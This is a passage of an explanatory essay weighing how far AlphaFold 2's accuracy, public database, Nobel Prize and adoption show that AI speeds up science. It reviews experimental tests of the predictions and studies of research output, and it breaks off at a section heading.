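# The aftermath and limits of AlphaFold 2 as evidence about AI accelerating science

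## What AlphaFold 2 predicts, the public database and the Nobel Prize

AlphaFold 2 is a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presented it in late 2020, published the code in July 2021 and within another year had put predictions for nearly all catalogued proteins online for free. Two of the people who led the work, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 2 comes up often in debates over how much AI will speed up science, and its makers encourage this. *AlphaFold* (2025), a five-year retrospective by Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, calls it "the template for how AI can accelerate all of science". But a tool can be accurate and popular without speeding up research as a whole, so the evidence on accuracy, use and speed needs to be considered separately.

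### Proteins and their structures

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Almost all organisms build their proteins from the same 20 kinds, and a chain can run from a few dozen amino acids to several thousand. Their order is the protein's sequence. DNA encodes that order, so anyone who has read an organism's genes can easily work out the sequences of its proteins. Inside the cell, the chain folds into a particular shape, called its structure, which largely determines what the protein does.

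Drug designers care about structures for this reason. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) give the example of HIV-1 protease, an enzyme the virus needs to replicate. Researchers published its structure in 1989, others designed molecules to fit its binding site, and US regulators approved the first of the resulting drugs in 1995.

Finding a protein's structure by experiment is slow. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. Many proteins crystallise only after long trial and error, and some never do. A newer method, cryo-electron microscopy, doesn't need a crystal, but its instruments cost millions of dollars. Hill and Stein estimate that a single structure takes months to years of work and costs something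 like $100,000 or more.

Since the early 1970s researchers have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), and since the 1990s they have had to do so to publish. The archive now has about 250,000 entries, many of them repeat studies of the same protein. When AlphaFold's predictions came out in 2021, it covered about one known protein in 4,000. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* (Varadi, Anyango and colleagues, 2021) gives the counts as some 55,000 distinct proteins in the archive and almost 220 million known sequences.

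Biochemists had reason to think that computation could fill the gap. The American scientist Christian Anfinsen found that a chemically unfolded protein would refold into the same shape every time, and in 1961 he concluded that the sequence alone fixes the structure. A program should therefore, in principle, need only the sequence. But Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a chain of only 100 amino acids could take on the order of 10^47 shapes. A random search through them would take longer than the age of the universe, while a real protein folds in milliseconds. A program that predicts structures has to find a shortcut to the final shape. It does not have to reproduce the route the chain takes, and AlphaFold 2 does not. How proteins physically fold remains a separate research subject.

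### CASP and the 2020 result

In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years to measure progress. The organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just determined but not yet released, and assessors compare the teams' predictions with the experimental structures. To calculate the main score, assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one as closely as possible and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within a set distance of their true position. They average that percentage over several distances, typically between 1 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a small atom). A perfect prediction scores 100, but assessors had long treated 90 as equal to an experiment because experimental structures contain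 errors too.

Through 2016, the best teams' average scores rarely got above 40. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached about 90 at the CASP14 contest in 2020.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure mostly from evolutionary evidence. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to accompany a matching mutation in the other, so that, for example, a positive charge on one stays paired with a negative charge on the other. AlphaFold 2 searches databases for related sequences from other species and lines them up. A neural network then refines two tables, one of the aligned sequences and one of the estimated distances between every pair of amino acids, using each to update the other. A second part of the network turns the result into atomic coordinates, which the program feeds back through the network a few times.

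AlphaFold 2 seems to do more than look up similar cases in the PDB, on which DeepMind trained it. In DeepMind's own tests, it did nearly as well when it had no related experimental structure to work from. *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' technical background paper to the Nobel Prize, also rejects the lookup explanation, because possible shapes vastly outnumber the archived ones. Its "probable explanation" is that the network has in effect learned an energy function, a rule for which distances between atoms are physically favourable. The paper adds that without decades of deposited experimental structures there would have been nothing to train on.

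### How to read a prediction

Every AlphaFold prediction comes with the program's own estimate of its reliability. The score, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100, and each amino acid in the chain has one. The name stands for "predicted local distance difference test": the test is an older measure of how well a model matches the true structure in the neighbourhood of a given amino acid, and pLDDT is AlphaFold's forecast of the result. The database's maintainers give this guidance:

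| pLDDT | How to read that part of the structure |
|---|---|
| Above 90 | High accuracy; usable for detailed work such as describing a binding site |
| 70 to 90 | The path of the chain is generally right |
| 50 to 70 | Low confidence; use with caution |
| Below 50 | Very low confidence; the protein probably has no fixed shape here |

A low pLDDT score can be informative because it tends to mark the floppy stretches, found in many proteins, that never settle into one shape. But the file contains coordinates for every stretch regardless of score, so a user who ignores the colours that show the score will see a definite shape, usually something like loose spaghetti, where there may be none.

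The pLDDT score is also local, so high values throughout a protein do not guarantee that its parts are correctly arranged. A large protein often consists of several compact units, called domains, and AlphaFold can place every atom correctly within each domain but get the angle between the domains wrong. A separate output, the predicted aligned error, estimates how far off one part of the protein is likely to be when the predicted and true structures are aligned on another part.

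### The AlphaFold Database

Running AlphaFold 2 takes some computing skill and up to several hours per protein, whereas looking up a finished prediction takes seconds. DeepMind therefore ran the program in bulk and published the predictions with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a branch of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory that hosts many of biology's shared databases. The database launched on 22 July 2021, according to EMBL-EBI's list of announcements.

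The first release had about 365,000 structures from 21 species, including humans, mice, maize and the main malaria parasite. In December 2021, DeepMind added about 560,000 more, covering most of Swiss-Prot, the hand-curated part of the protein catalogue UniProt. In July 2022, it added most of the rest of UniProt, bringing the total to over 200 million. This last release was rougher than the earlier ones because most of its structures came from a single run of the model. For Swiss-Prot and the selected species, DeepMind had run five versions of the model and kept the most confident answer. Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues (2023) report in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* that a numerical bug also degraded about 4% of the database, or more than eight million structures, until it was corrected in November 2022.

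The database left out protein chains shorter than 16 amino acids or longer than 2,700 (1,280 in the bulk release), as well as isoforms (alternative versions of the same protein). It also left out viral proteins, a conspicuous gap because the database opened during a pandemic, although anyone with the code could use it to predict their structures.

The maintainers have since filled several of these gaps. They added isoforms in October 2025, then viral proteins and the first complexes (proteins bound together) in 2026. As of September 2026, the home page of EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* gives the total as over 260 million predictions, though a paragraph further down the page still has "over 200 million".

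These totals count sequences, many of which are near-copies of one another in different species. When researchers grouped 214 million predictions by sequence and then by shape, and removed fragments, they were left with 2.3 million clusters of two or more similar structures. This redundancy matters when DeepMind says, as it often does, that the database achieved what would have taken "hundreds of millions of years" by experiment. The figure seems to come from multiplying 200 million structures by a year or more each, but nobody would ever have done most of those experiments.

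User numbers have grown steadily. More than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2 by October 2024, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins' secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024). EMBL announced on 7 October 2025 that the database had over three million users, and its release of 16 March 2026, *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*, puts the number at over 3.4 million.

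Neither announcement defines a user. EMBL reported three million "people", which DeepMind's retrospective changed to "researchers". The count doesn't support that stronger claim, because a crystallographer who consults the database daily and a student who once looked up haemoglobin each count as one user. The total is also cumulative, so it can only rise. The numbers do show that the database has reached many people, including, according to DeepMind, more than a million users in low- and middle-income countries, where few laboratories could spend $100,000 on a structure. Finding out how much those people rely on the predictions, and whether any of them finished a project sooner, requires other data.

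### The 2024 Nobel Prize

On 9 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the chemistry prize in two halves. According to its press release, *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024), one half went to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design". The other half, "for protein structure prediction", went jointly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, and John Jumper, who had led the AlphaFold 2 work with him.

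Protein design starts with a desired shape, possibly one that no living thing has ever made, and looks for an amino acid sequence that will fold into it, which is the reverse of predicting a natural protein's shape from its sequence. In the late 1990s, Baker's group wrote a program called Rosetta that predicted structures by piecing together short fragments of known proteins and searching for low-energy arrangements. The group later used it for design. They drew a fold that did not appear in the PDB, used Rosetta to find a sequence of 93 amino acids for it, and put the corresponding gene into bacteria. They then determined the structure of the protein the bacteria produced, and it closely matched the drawing. Baker published this protein, Top7, in 2003.

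Protein design worked 17 years before structure prediction did. The Nobel committee's explanation is that designers can choose regular, idealised targets, while anyone predicting a natural protein has to take whatever irregular shape evolution produced. Designing a protein that does a job is harder than designing one that holds a shape. The first enzymes that Baker's group designed from scratch, in 2008, worked slowly compared with natural ones until rounds of laboratory evolution improved them.

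Hassabis and Jumper received the prize four years after CASP14. Baker waited 21 years after Top7, and Anfinsen waited 11 years after his conclusion about sequence and shape. The AlphaFold award was unusually early, as Hill and Stein say, although John Kendrew and Max Perutz won the prize in 1962, only a few years after producing the first protein structures.

Four years is too short for much to have happened in medicine, and the Nobel committee did not base its case on medical results. In its technical paper, the committee credits AlphaFold 2 with solving the prediction problem for single-chain proteins, to within about 1 ångström along the backbone, and describes both protein design and structure prediction as "largely solved". It also claims a "huge impact" on biological research. The evidence it gives for this across its documents is the size of the database, the two million users and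 a handful of examples, such as a bacterial enzyme behind antibiotic resistance and enzymes that break down plastic. In the popular version, the committee describes work that took years and now takes minutes, but it is referring to obtaining one structure. The prize is good evidence that expert chemists regard the predictions as accurate, but it does not measure how fast biology advances.

### The end of the AlphaFold team

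In June 2026 Jumper announced that he was leaving DeepMind after nearly nine years to join Anthropic, a rival AI company. Both companies confirmed the move to Constantin (2026), in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind*. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, went with him. At the end of July the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. According to a summary in Chinese, 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), most of the original authors had moved to other teams over the preceding year, and nearly a quarter of DeepMind's full-time authors had left the company. Some went to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery firm that DeepMind's parent company set up in 2021.

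Pushmeet Kohli, who runs DeepMind's science programme, told the newspaper that the laboratory had changed its strategy. For nine years it had built each project around one grand scientific challenge with a clear goal. It now focuses on general systems, built on its Gemini language models, that assist scientists and may eventually automate parts of their work. A DeepMind spokesperson added that many of the moves were more than a year old, and the database and prediction server remain online.

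Moult, the co-founder of CASP, was not surprised. He told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that structural biology still has plenty of unsolved problems, including how proteins switch between shapes and how other molecules bind to them. But he said DeepMind had picked structure prediction as a problem "where they could show whether they succeeded or not in a clean way", and it had succeeded.

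## Tests of the predictions against experiment

CASP14 showed that AlphaFold 2 usually gets the fold of a single protein right. A biologist may also need to know how far to trust the predicted position of a particular atom, whether the protein has other shapes, what it binds to and where a drug would sit in it. Researchers have tested the predictions on all of these points, and the results are generally worse the further the question is from the fold of a single chain.

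### Single proteins

Researchers usually check a prediction by comparing it with the experimental structure in the PDB. But experimental structures contain errors too, and after CASP14 the contest's organisers suggested that AlphaFold's structure might be more accurate where the X-ray data are unclear.

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold predictions and deposited models with X-ray data. An X-ray experiment yields a map of where the electrons are, and crystallographers fit a model of the protein into it. The group computed maps for 102 proteins from a six-month window after AlphaFold 2's release, without using the deposited models. They used AlphaFold predictions as a starting point for the maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. The deposited models still fitted far better, with an average correlation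 of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions. Part of the gap came from predictions that were slightly warped over long distances, but correcting for this raised their average correlation only to 0.67.

The size of the errors depended heavily on pLDDT. The figures below give the distance between the predicted and deposited positions of each amino acid's central carbon atom. The last row is a baseline from 926 pairs of experimental structures, each pair showing one protein in two crystal forms.

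| | Median difference | More than 2 Å apart |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two experimental structures | 0.3 Å | 5% |

In regions that AlphaFold 2 predicts with very high confidence, the typical error is small, about twice the difference between two experimental structures of the same protein. But one in ten amino acids in these regions is off by more than 2 Å, which is longer than most chemical bonds.

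Side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone and do much of the protein's chemistry, were less reliable. Among amino acids with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% had a side chain in a clearly different position from the deposited one, and 7% had one that was incompatible with the X-ray data, compared with baseline figures of 6% and 2%. Terwilliger and colleagues found the same 7% error rate among the 733 amino acids that the original papers on these proteins mentioned by name, although evolution might be expected to give AlphaFold better evidence about the parts that matter most.

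These results were similar to the error estimates DeepMind had already published. The sample was also an easy one, since 86% of the amino acids in it had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins. An error of 1 Å doesn't matter for comparing distantly related proteins, whose structures often differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, but it does matter for fitting a drug into a pocket.

### Proteins that change shape

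Many proteins work by switching between different shapes, called conformations. Haemoglobin has one that binds oxygen tightly, which helps it pick up oxygen in the lungs, and another that releases it in the tissues. AlphaFold 2 normally predicts only one of a protein's conformations.

This follows from how DeepMind trained it. A PDB entry usually records one conformation, often the most stable, and the training rewarded the network only for reproducing the deposited structure. The evolutionary evidence also favors a single conformation, because one usually dominates the signal in the aligned sequences. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* calls this the "one-sequence-one-structure paradigm".

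Floppy stretches of a protein also get a low pLDDT, because they leave no clear trace in an X-ray map and so give a prediction no single experimental structure to match. But *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) points out that AlphaFold 2 folds some repetitive disordered sequences into neat coils with high confidence.

Fold-switching proteins, which completely change part of their structure, are an especially hard test. One end of the bacterial protein RfaH, for example, is a bundle of helices that refolds into sheets when RfaH binds a particular enzyme and stretch of DNA. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, collected 92 fold switchers with both structures in the PDB. They counted a success only when the predictions included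 both versions of the part that switches. AlphaFold 2, run normally, succeeded on 11 of the 92, and its 2024 successor, AlphaFold 3, on 7. AF-cluster, the best of the techniques for predicting a second shape, succeeded on 18. All methods together, with more than 280,000 predictions, succeeded on 32, or 35%.

Even that figure overstates success in practice, because a user would have to know which predictions to keep. About 30% of AF-cluster's predictions matched neither known structure, as did nearly 70% of its most confident ones. AlphaFold 2's training data also probably included both structures of the 92 proteins. When the group tested seven proteins outside the training data, roughly 280,000 further predictions produced one success.

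Researchers disagree about what the successes mean. In *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2* (2023), Wayment-Steele, Ojoawo and colleagues introduced AF-cluster, a method that sorts a protein's relatives into groups of similar sequences and runs AlphaFold 2 on each group. They theorized that different groups carry evolutionary evidence for different conformations, and that AlphaFold 2 can use this evidence. If so, AF-cluster should work on conformations that nobody has seen before.

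Lauren Porter's group at the US National Institutes of Health thinks AlphaFold 2 is reproducing structures stored during training. *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2* (Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2024) reports that random samples of sequences worked better than the clusters. Chakravarty and colleagues also gave a version of AlphaFold 2 only the switching end of RfaH, without related sequences and so without evolutionary evidence. All 25 predictions were helical, as in the PDB entry for the whole protein, but in the laboratory that fragment forms sheets on its own.

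Wayment-Steele's group replied that the evolutionary signal must matter, because scrambling it within the successful clusters made the predictions worse. Lee and Porter answered with CFold, a copy of AlphaFold 2's network that other researchers had retrained on a PDB stripped of alternative conformations. None of the 1,200 structures CFold predicted from those 12 clusters matched experiment. CFold learned from fewer structures, so it may simply be a weaker network, but it did predict one correct structure for each of the two proteins when given all the related sequences. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2025) had used the same approach. For fold switchers, the evidence now favours the view that AlphaFold 2 relies on memory of its training structures. That counts against the Nobel committee's suggestion that AlphaFold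 2 has in effect learned a general rule for which arrangements are physically favourable.

Fold switchers make up perhaps 4 or 5% of proteins. More ordinary movements, such as two domains closing like a hinge, leave most of the protein's internal contacts intact, and the same network predicts them better. CFold correctly predicted 57% of the alternative conformations withheld from its training, mostly those that involved small or moderate changes.

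Newer systems aim to produce the whole range of shapes a protein takes. Lewis, Hempel and colleagues built one, BioEmu, at Microsoft and described it in *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (2025). BioEmu keeps the part of AlphaFold 2 that processes the sequence and adds a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a structure and so produces a different one each time. They trained it on the AlphaFold Database, more than 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular motion and about 500,000 laboratory measurements of protein stability.

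The team tested BioEmu on around 100 proteins with known changes of shape. An experimental structure counted as reproduced if at least one sample in a thousand came close enough to it. For large domain movements, BioEmu reproduced 83% of the structures to within 3 Å. For 34 "cryptic" pockets, which appear only in some conformations, it reproduced the drug-binding shape in 86% of cases and the unbound shape in 56%, to within 1.5 Å. Memorization of the training data doesn't seem to explain these results, because a version trained without AlphaFold 2's processed sequences and without close relatives of the test proteins did about as well.

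Finding a shape that a protein takes is easier than predicting how much time the protein spends in it. The ratio of the times spent in two shapes is e^(ΔG/RT), where ΔG is the difference in free energy and RT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. Lewis and colleagues report errors of around 1 kilocalorie per mole. That is good by the standards of the field, but an error of that size would turn an even split between two shapes into a predicted split of roughly 84% to 16%.

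Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested BioEmu independently in *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics* and found problems with the proportions of shapes it predicts. BioEmu produced both the bound and unbound shapes for nine of ten proteins, but most of its samples resembled the bound shape, which should be the less common one when there is nothing to bind. It also failed to distinguish cancer-driving mutations from incidental ones in the three proteins tested.

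BioEmu2, which Microsoft presented in November 2026, can also handle DNA, RNA, drugs and several proteins at once. Gastegger, Foster and colleagues (2026) report in *BioEmu2* that the model finds about half of the states that appear in long simulations of proteins and protein complexes, with energy errors of 0.7 to 1.2 kilocalories per mole. Those scores measure agreement with simulations, which have their own errors. The original BioEmu still does better on single proteins.

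### Complexes

AlphaFold 2 was originally designed for single protein chains, and DeepMind released a version for complexes, AlphaFold-Multimer, in October 2021. In DeepMind's tests on more than 4,000 recent structures, it predicted the interface between two chains at least roughly correctly about 70% of the time. Its predictions were highly accurate for about a quarter of interfaces between different proteins and a third of those between identical ones.

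CASP16, held in 2024, is the latest CASP with published results. Most teams built their methods on AlphaFold-Multimer or AlphaFold 3. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* concludes that predicting complexes "remains an unsolved challenge". More than 30% of the targets were very difficult, and each team got only about a quarter of those right. CASP17 stopped taking predictions on 31 August 2026 and holds its conference in December.

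Antibodies were the main difficulty at CASP16. AlphaFold relies on matching mutations between two proteins, much as it does within a single protein. But an antibody and its target have not evolved together, because the immune system develops the antibody within weeks. The loops that bind the target are also the most variable part of the antibody.

The complexes added to the AlphaFold Database in March 2026 were selected from a much larger set of predictions. In *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, Han, Tsenkov and colleagues describe predicting about 23 million homodimers, or pairs of identical proteins. Only 1.75 million, around 7%, passed their confidence threshold and went into the database. According to EMBL, 18 million lower-confidence pairs are available as a separate download.

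The 7% isn't a success rate, because many proteins never pair with themselves and the program had to join two copies of each one regardless. A low score is therefore often the right result. To choose the threshold, Han and colleagues used 1,968 known homodimers and 2,211 proteins known to stay single, all from PDB entries released after the training data ended. Of the predictions that passed, 86% were real pairs. Only 66% of the known homodimers passed, so the lower-confidence predictions probably include many correct ones.

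The 86% may not hold for the whole database either. Nearly half of the test proteins were real pairs, and by these figures about 210 of the 2,211 single proteins, or roughly one in ten, also passed. If real pairs are rarer among the 23 million, false ones will make up a larger share of those that pass, although two further filters should remove some. The test also measured only whether the score separates pairs from single proteins, not whether the two copies touch in the right place.

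Predictions for pairs of different proteins are less advanced. Fewer than 1% of 7.6 million candidate pairs passed the same threshold, even though all came from a catalogue of likely physical interactions. Those that passed tended to be pairs of similar proteins, so Han and colleagues suspect that the threshold is biased towards homodimers and are working on a better one.

### Drug binding

Docking programs compute whether and how a small molecule fits into a protein. Studies of docking with AlphaFold 2's structures have produced seemingly contradictory results.

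Retrospective studies check whether docking puts a drug back in its known position in a protein. Karelina, Noh and Dror (2023), in *How accurately can one predict drug binding modes using AlphaFold models?*, did this for G protein-coupled receptors, which more than a third of US-approved drugs target. AlphaFold 2 modelled the binding pockets much more accurately than older methods did, but docking placed the drugs no more accurately in its models than in the older ones, and much less accurately than in experimental structures. For a broader collection of proteins, *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery* gives docking success rates of about 20% with AlphaFold 2 models and 40% with experimental structures.

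In a prospective screen, researchers dock a large library of molecules, then test the most promising ones in the laboratory. Lyu and colleagues (*Science*, 2024) screened against two receptors, sigma-2 and serotonin 2A, using both AlphaFold 2 models and experimental structures. The share of tested molecules that worked was similar for the models and the experimental structures.

Results for a third receptor, TAAR1, a target for antipsychotic drugs, were at least as good. In *AlphaFold accelerated discovery of psychotropic agonists targeting the trace amine–associated receptor 1*, 60% of the molecules chosen with AlphaFold 2 models activated the receptor. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* gives the count as 18 of 30, compared with 7 of 32 for a conventional model. Another team later screened molecules against the experimental structure with essentially the same docking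 program. Their paper, *Structure based discovery of antipsychotic-like TAAR1 agonists*, reports a substantially lower hit rate but similar binding strength.

Both sets of results can be true because a screen can succeed with a pocket that would fail a retrospective test. A known drug fits the pocket in a specific way, sometimes down to the angle of one side chain. AlphaFold 2 gets some side chains wrong, as Terwilliger and colleagues found, and a single one pointing into the pocket can block the drug's true position. A screen only has to find a few dozen good molecules in a huge library, and different molecules will fit a pocket with a slightly different but realistic arrangement. Many of those may also bind to the real protein, because its side chains move. When Lyu and colleagues determined the structure of the serotonin receptor with one of their new molecules in it, the pocket had shifted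 towards AlphaFold's version, which gives this explanation some direct support.

The prospective evidence is still thin, though. It comes from three receptors for which chemists already knew binding molecules. For TAAR1, the researchers generated 100 models and kept those that best separated known binders from decoys, which nobody can do for a target with no known binders. *Benchmarking AlphaFold‐enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery* reports that docking also performed poorly in a wider test on 296 essential proteins of the bacterium *E. coli*, where it predicted widespread binding for both antibacterial and inactive compounds.

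### What newer systems have changed

Some of these limits are specific to AlphaFold 2. It accepts only amino acid sequences, so it can't model a protein with a drug, a metal ion or a piece of DNA in place. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, predicts the protein together with such molecules, and several other systems now do the same. Users no longer have to fit a molecule into a rigid pocket that AlphaFold predicted without it.

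AlphaFold 3 is less dependable on complexes unlike those in its training data. *Stable simulations do not guarantee functional engagement* gives the example of the liver drug seladelpar and two related receptors, whose drug-bound structures were too recent to be in the training data. All five predictions for one receptor placed the drug close to its experimental position, but four of the five for the other were wrong by about 8 Å. AlphaFold 3 ranked the remaining, closer prediction last, so a chemist without an experimental structure would have discarded it.

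A 2025 paper in Nature Communications tested whether such systems have learned the physics of binding. The researchers altered the pockets of two proteins, either removing the amino acids that hold the molecule or filling the space with bulky ones. According to Lee and Porter's summary, the programs still placed molecules in the same spot with high confidence.

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), a successor to AlphaFold 3 for its own drug work. The company tested it on Runs N' Poses, a public benchmark that sorts protein–drug complexes by their similarity to the training data. On the least similar group, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. On 334 antibody–antigen complexes, it produced 2.3 times as many highly accurate predictions. These are large gains on the two problems where AlphaFold 3 was weakest, but they don't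 mean that either is solved, since doubling a success rate of 20%, for example, would still leave most predictions wrong.

According to Lee and Porter, no program can reliably pick out new fold switchers from genome sequences. Gastegger and colleagues say that BioEmu2's predicted speeds for slow binding and folding are not yet quantitatively accurate. Systems built on AlphaFold can also repeat its mistakes. Both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 predict that pro-interleukin-18, the precursor of an immune signalling protein, has the same shape as the finished protein, but experiments show that the precursor's shape is substantially different. *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space (2026)* warns that an error like this can affect the whole range of shapes BioEmu predicts.

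## What changed in research and drug development after the release

Researchers continued to deposit experimental protein structures in the PDB at the old rate or slightly above it after AlphaFold 2's release in July 2021, which suggests that it has not so far replaced laboratory work. The most detailed study of the question is an April 2026 working paper by Hill and Stein, who counted 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, excluding coronavirus proteins and batches of near-identical entries.

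For over 60% of the deposits near the end of the period, researchers had collected the data after AlphaFold 2's release, so most of them did not come from a backlog of old projects. Journals, including the most selective ones, also kept publishing the results at about the same rate.

Hill and Stein also found little sign that researchers had switched to proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts badly. The average pLDDT of the proteins being solved dropped by one point, on a measure with a standard deviation of more than ten. They note that Jerry Qian reached a different result in *AI in the Lab* (2026). Qian found that, within narrow classes of protein, structural biologists did move away from those with an average pLDDT above 90, especially where few other scientists had a use for the structure. Both findings can be right, since an average over the whole archive can hide changes within each class.

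Experiments remain useful partly because AlphaFold 2's predictions contain errors and usually show a single conformation. Experimenters can also choose the conditions, for instance by determining the protein's structure with a particular drug candidate attached. Hill and Stein raise the possibility that tenured specialists continue with experiments because they prefer the work they trained for.

A survey of structural biologists supports the first explanation. It comes from what appears to be a later draft of Hill and Stein's paper, quoted in a polemical blog post, the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's *What Was AlphaFold?* When respondents were asked whether they trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation, 29% said never, 42% said usually not and only 6% said always or most of the time. The post presents the 6% as the share who trust AlphaFold's findings, but trusting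 a prediction enough to skip validation is a much stricter standard.

### How experimenters use the predictions

The clearest change is in how crystallographers interpret X-ray data. A detector records the strength of each scattered wave but not its phase, the point in its cycle at which it arrives. Crystallographers need both to calculate where the atoms are. The usual solution is molecular replacement, which takes approximate phases from a similar known structure and refines the model against the data. As a rule of thumb, the known protein and the new one should share at least 30% of their sequence. Before 2021 the starting structure almost always came from an earlier experiment, so molecular replacement was least useful for the most unfamiliar proteins.

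AlphaFold 2 can supply the starting structure that molecular replacement needs when a protein has no close solved relative. Among X-ray structures of proteins with no detectable solved relative, just under half were solved by molecular replacement before the release, and the share then rose by 21 percentage points. For proteins with a close relative, the share was already above 90%, so it had little room to grow. By early 2024, among structures solved by molecular replacement with a reported source for the starting model, AlphaFold predictions were used for over half of those with no relative above the 30% threshold and about 10% of those with one.

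This helps with a difficult step, but only in a minority of projects. About 87% of the structures in Hill and Stein's sample had a sufficiently similar relative anyway. Molecular replacement also comes late in the process, after someone has produced and crystallised the protein.

The later draft apparently includes an estimate of the time spent on structure determination. According to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, laboratory researchers now spend 40% of their time on it, down from 47%. This modest change doesn't show how much sooner researchers finish a given structure.

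*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) measured adoption as the share of new structures whose papers cite AlphaFold 2. By 2024 that share was 38.7% for cryo-electron microscopy and 20.2% for X-ray crystallography. Adoption followed an S-curve, growing rapidly at first and then levelling off. A curve fitted only to about the first 18 months predicted the levelling off, so AlphaFold 2 spread quickly but in the same pattern as many earlier tools.

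Structures from papers that cite AlphaFold 2 fit their experimental data somewhat worse than other structures do. Sun and colleagues traced this to lower-resolution data, since the difference disappeared among structures with data of equal resolution. Researchers seem to use AlphaFold 2 for harder cases, so the average quality of the results is a misleading measure of the tool.

Citations are much rarer outside structural biology. Hill and Stein found that about 2% of the protein papers in their sample cited one of the three main AlphaFold papers in 2024. This probably understates AlphaFold's use, because biologists who look up a structure in the database may not cite it.

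### Research on previously unsolved proteins

Most scientists who need protein structures don't determine them themselves. To see whether AlphaFold 2's predictions changed these scientists' work, Hill and Stein used a difference-in-differences design on 546,646 proteins from Swiss-Prot. About 8% of the proteins already had an experimental structure when the AlphaFold Database opened, so a prediction added little. For the other 92%, a prediction was new information. If AlphaFold 2 made a difference, research on proteins without an experimental structure should have grown relative to research on proteins with one.

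The outcome was the number of papers that Swiss-Prot's curators had linked to each protein, excluding papers about determining structures. One example is a study of fertilisation in zebrafish by Andrea Pauli's laboratory. The group knew that an egg protein called Bouncer was essential but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold 2 predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction, and the group came to suspect that it joined two other sperm proteins to bind Bouncer. They then confirmed this in the laboratory.

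Solved proteins had far more papers to begin with, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of absolute numbers. Their model describes the expected number of papers on a protein as

exp(a + b × Unsolved + c × Post + d × Unsolved × Post)

where Unsolved is 1 for a previously unsolved protein and 0 otherwise, and Post is 1 from 2022 onwards. The coefficient d captures the extra growth of the unsolved group. When each paper is divided equally among the proteins it covers, d is 0.201. Since e^0.201 is about 1.22, research on unsolved proteins rose by 22% relative to research on solved ones. Other ways of counting papers give 16% and 25%, and by 2024 the gap had reached 35 to 40%. The later draft apparently puts the main range at 23 to 32%.

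AlphaFold 2 probably caused much of this. The two groups had grown at similar rates before 2021, and by 2024 papers on unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on solved ones. The result holds under a stricter test that counts a protein as solved if any protein sharing 30% of its sequence had a solved structure, although the estimates shrink to between 7 and 17%.

But the 22% is a relative figure, and the number of recorded papers fell in both groups. The coefficient c is −0.497, which means a drop of 39% for solved proteins. For unsolved proteins, c + d is −0.296, a drop of 26%. Dividing the fractions that remained, 0.744 by 0.608, gives 1.22, hence the 22%. The fall is probably due mostly to curation delays, since Swiss-Prot's staff take years to work through the literature. The data therefore can't show whether total output grew.

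A shift in attention could produce the whole effect. Hill and Stein's averages for 2017 to 2020 imply that unsolved proteins received roughly 44% of the papers. If the total had stayed constant and about one paper in twenty had moved from a solved protein to an unsolved one, the relative increase would also have been 22%. That shift would still be worthwhile if the neglected proteins turned out to matter, but it would change the direction of research, not its pace. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight*, an article from Hill's business school, describes the findings as scientists making "faster discoveries". Hill and Stein estimated how many structures and papers appeared and which proteins they concerned, but not how long any discovery took.

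### Whether experiments reached new territory

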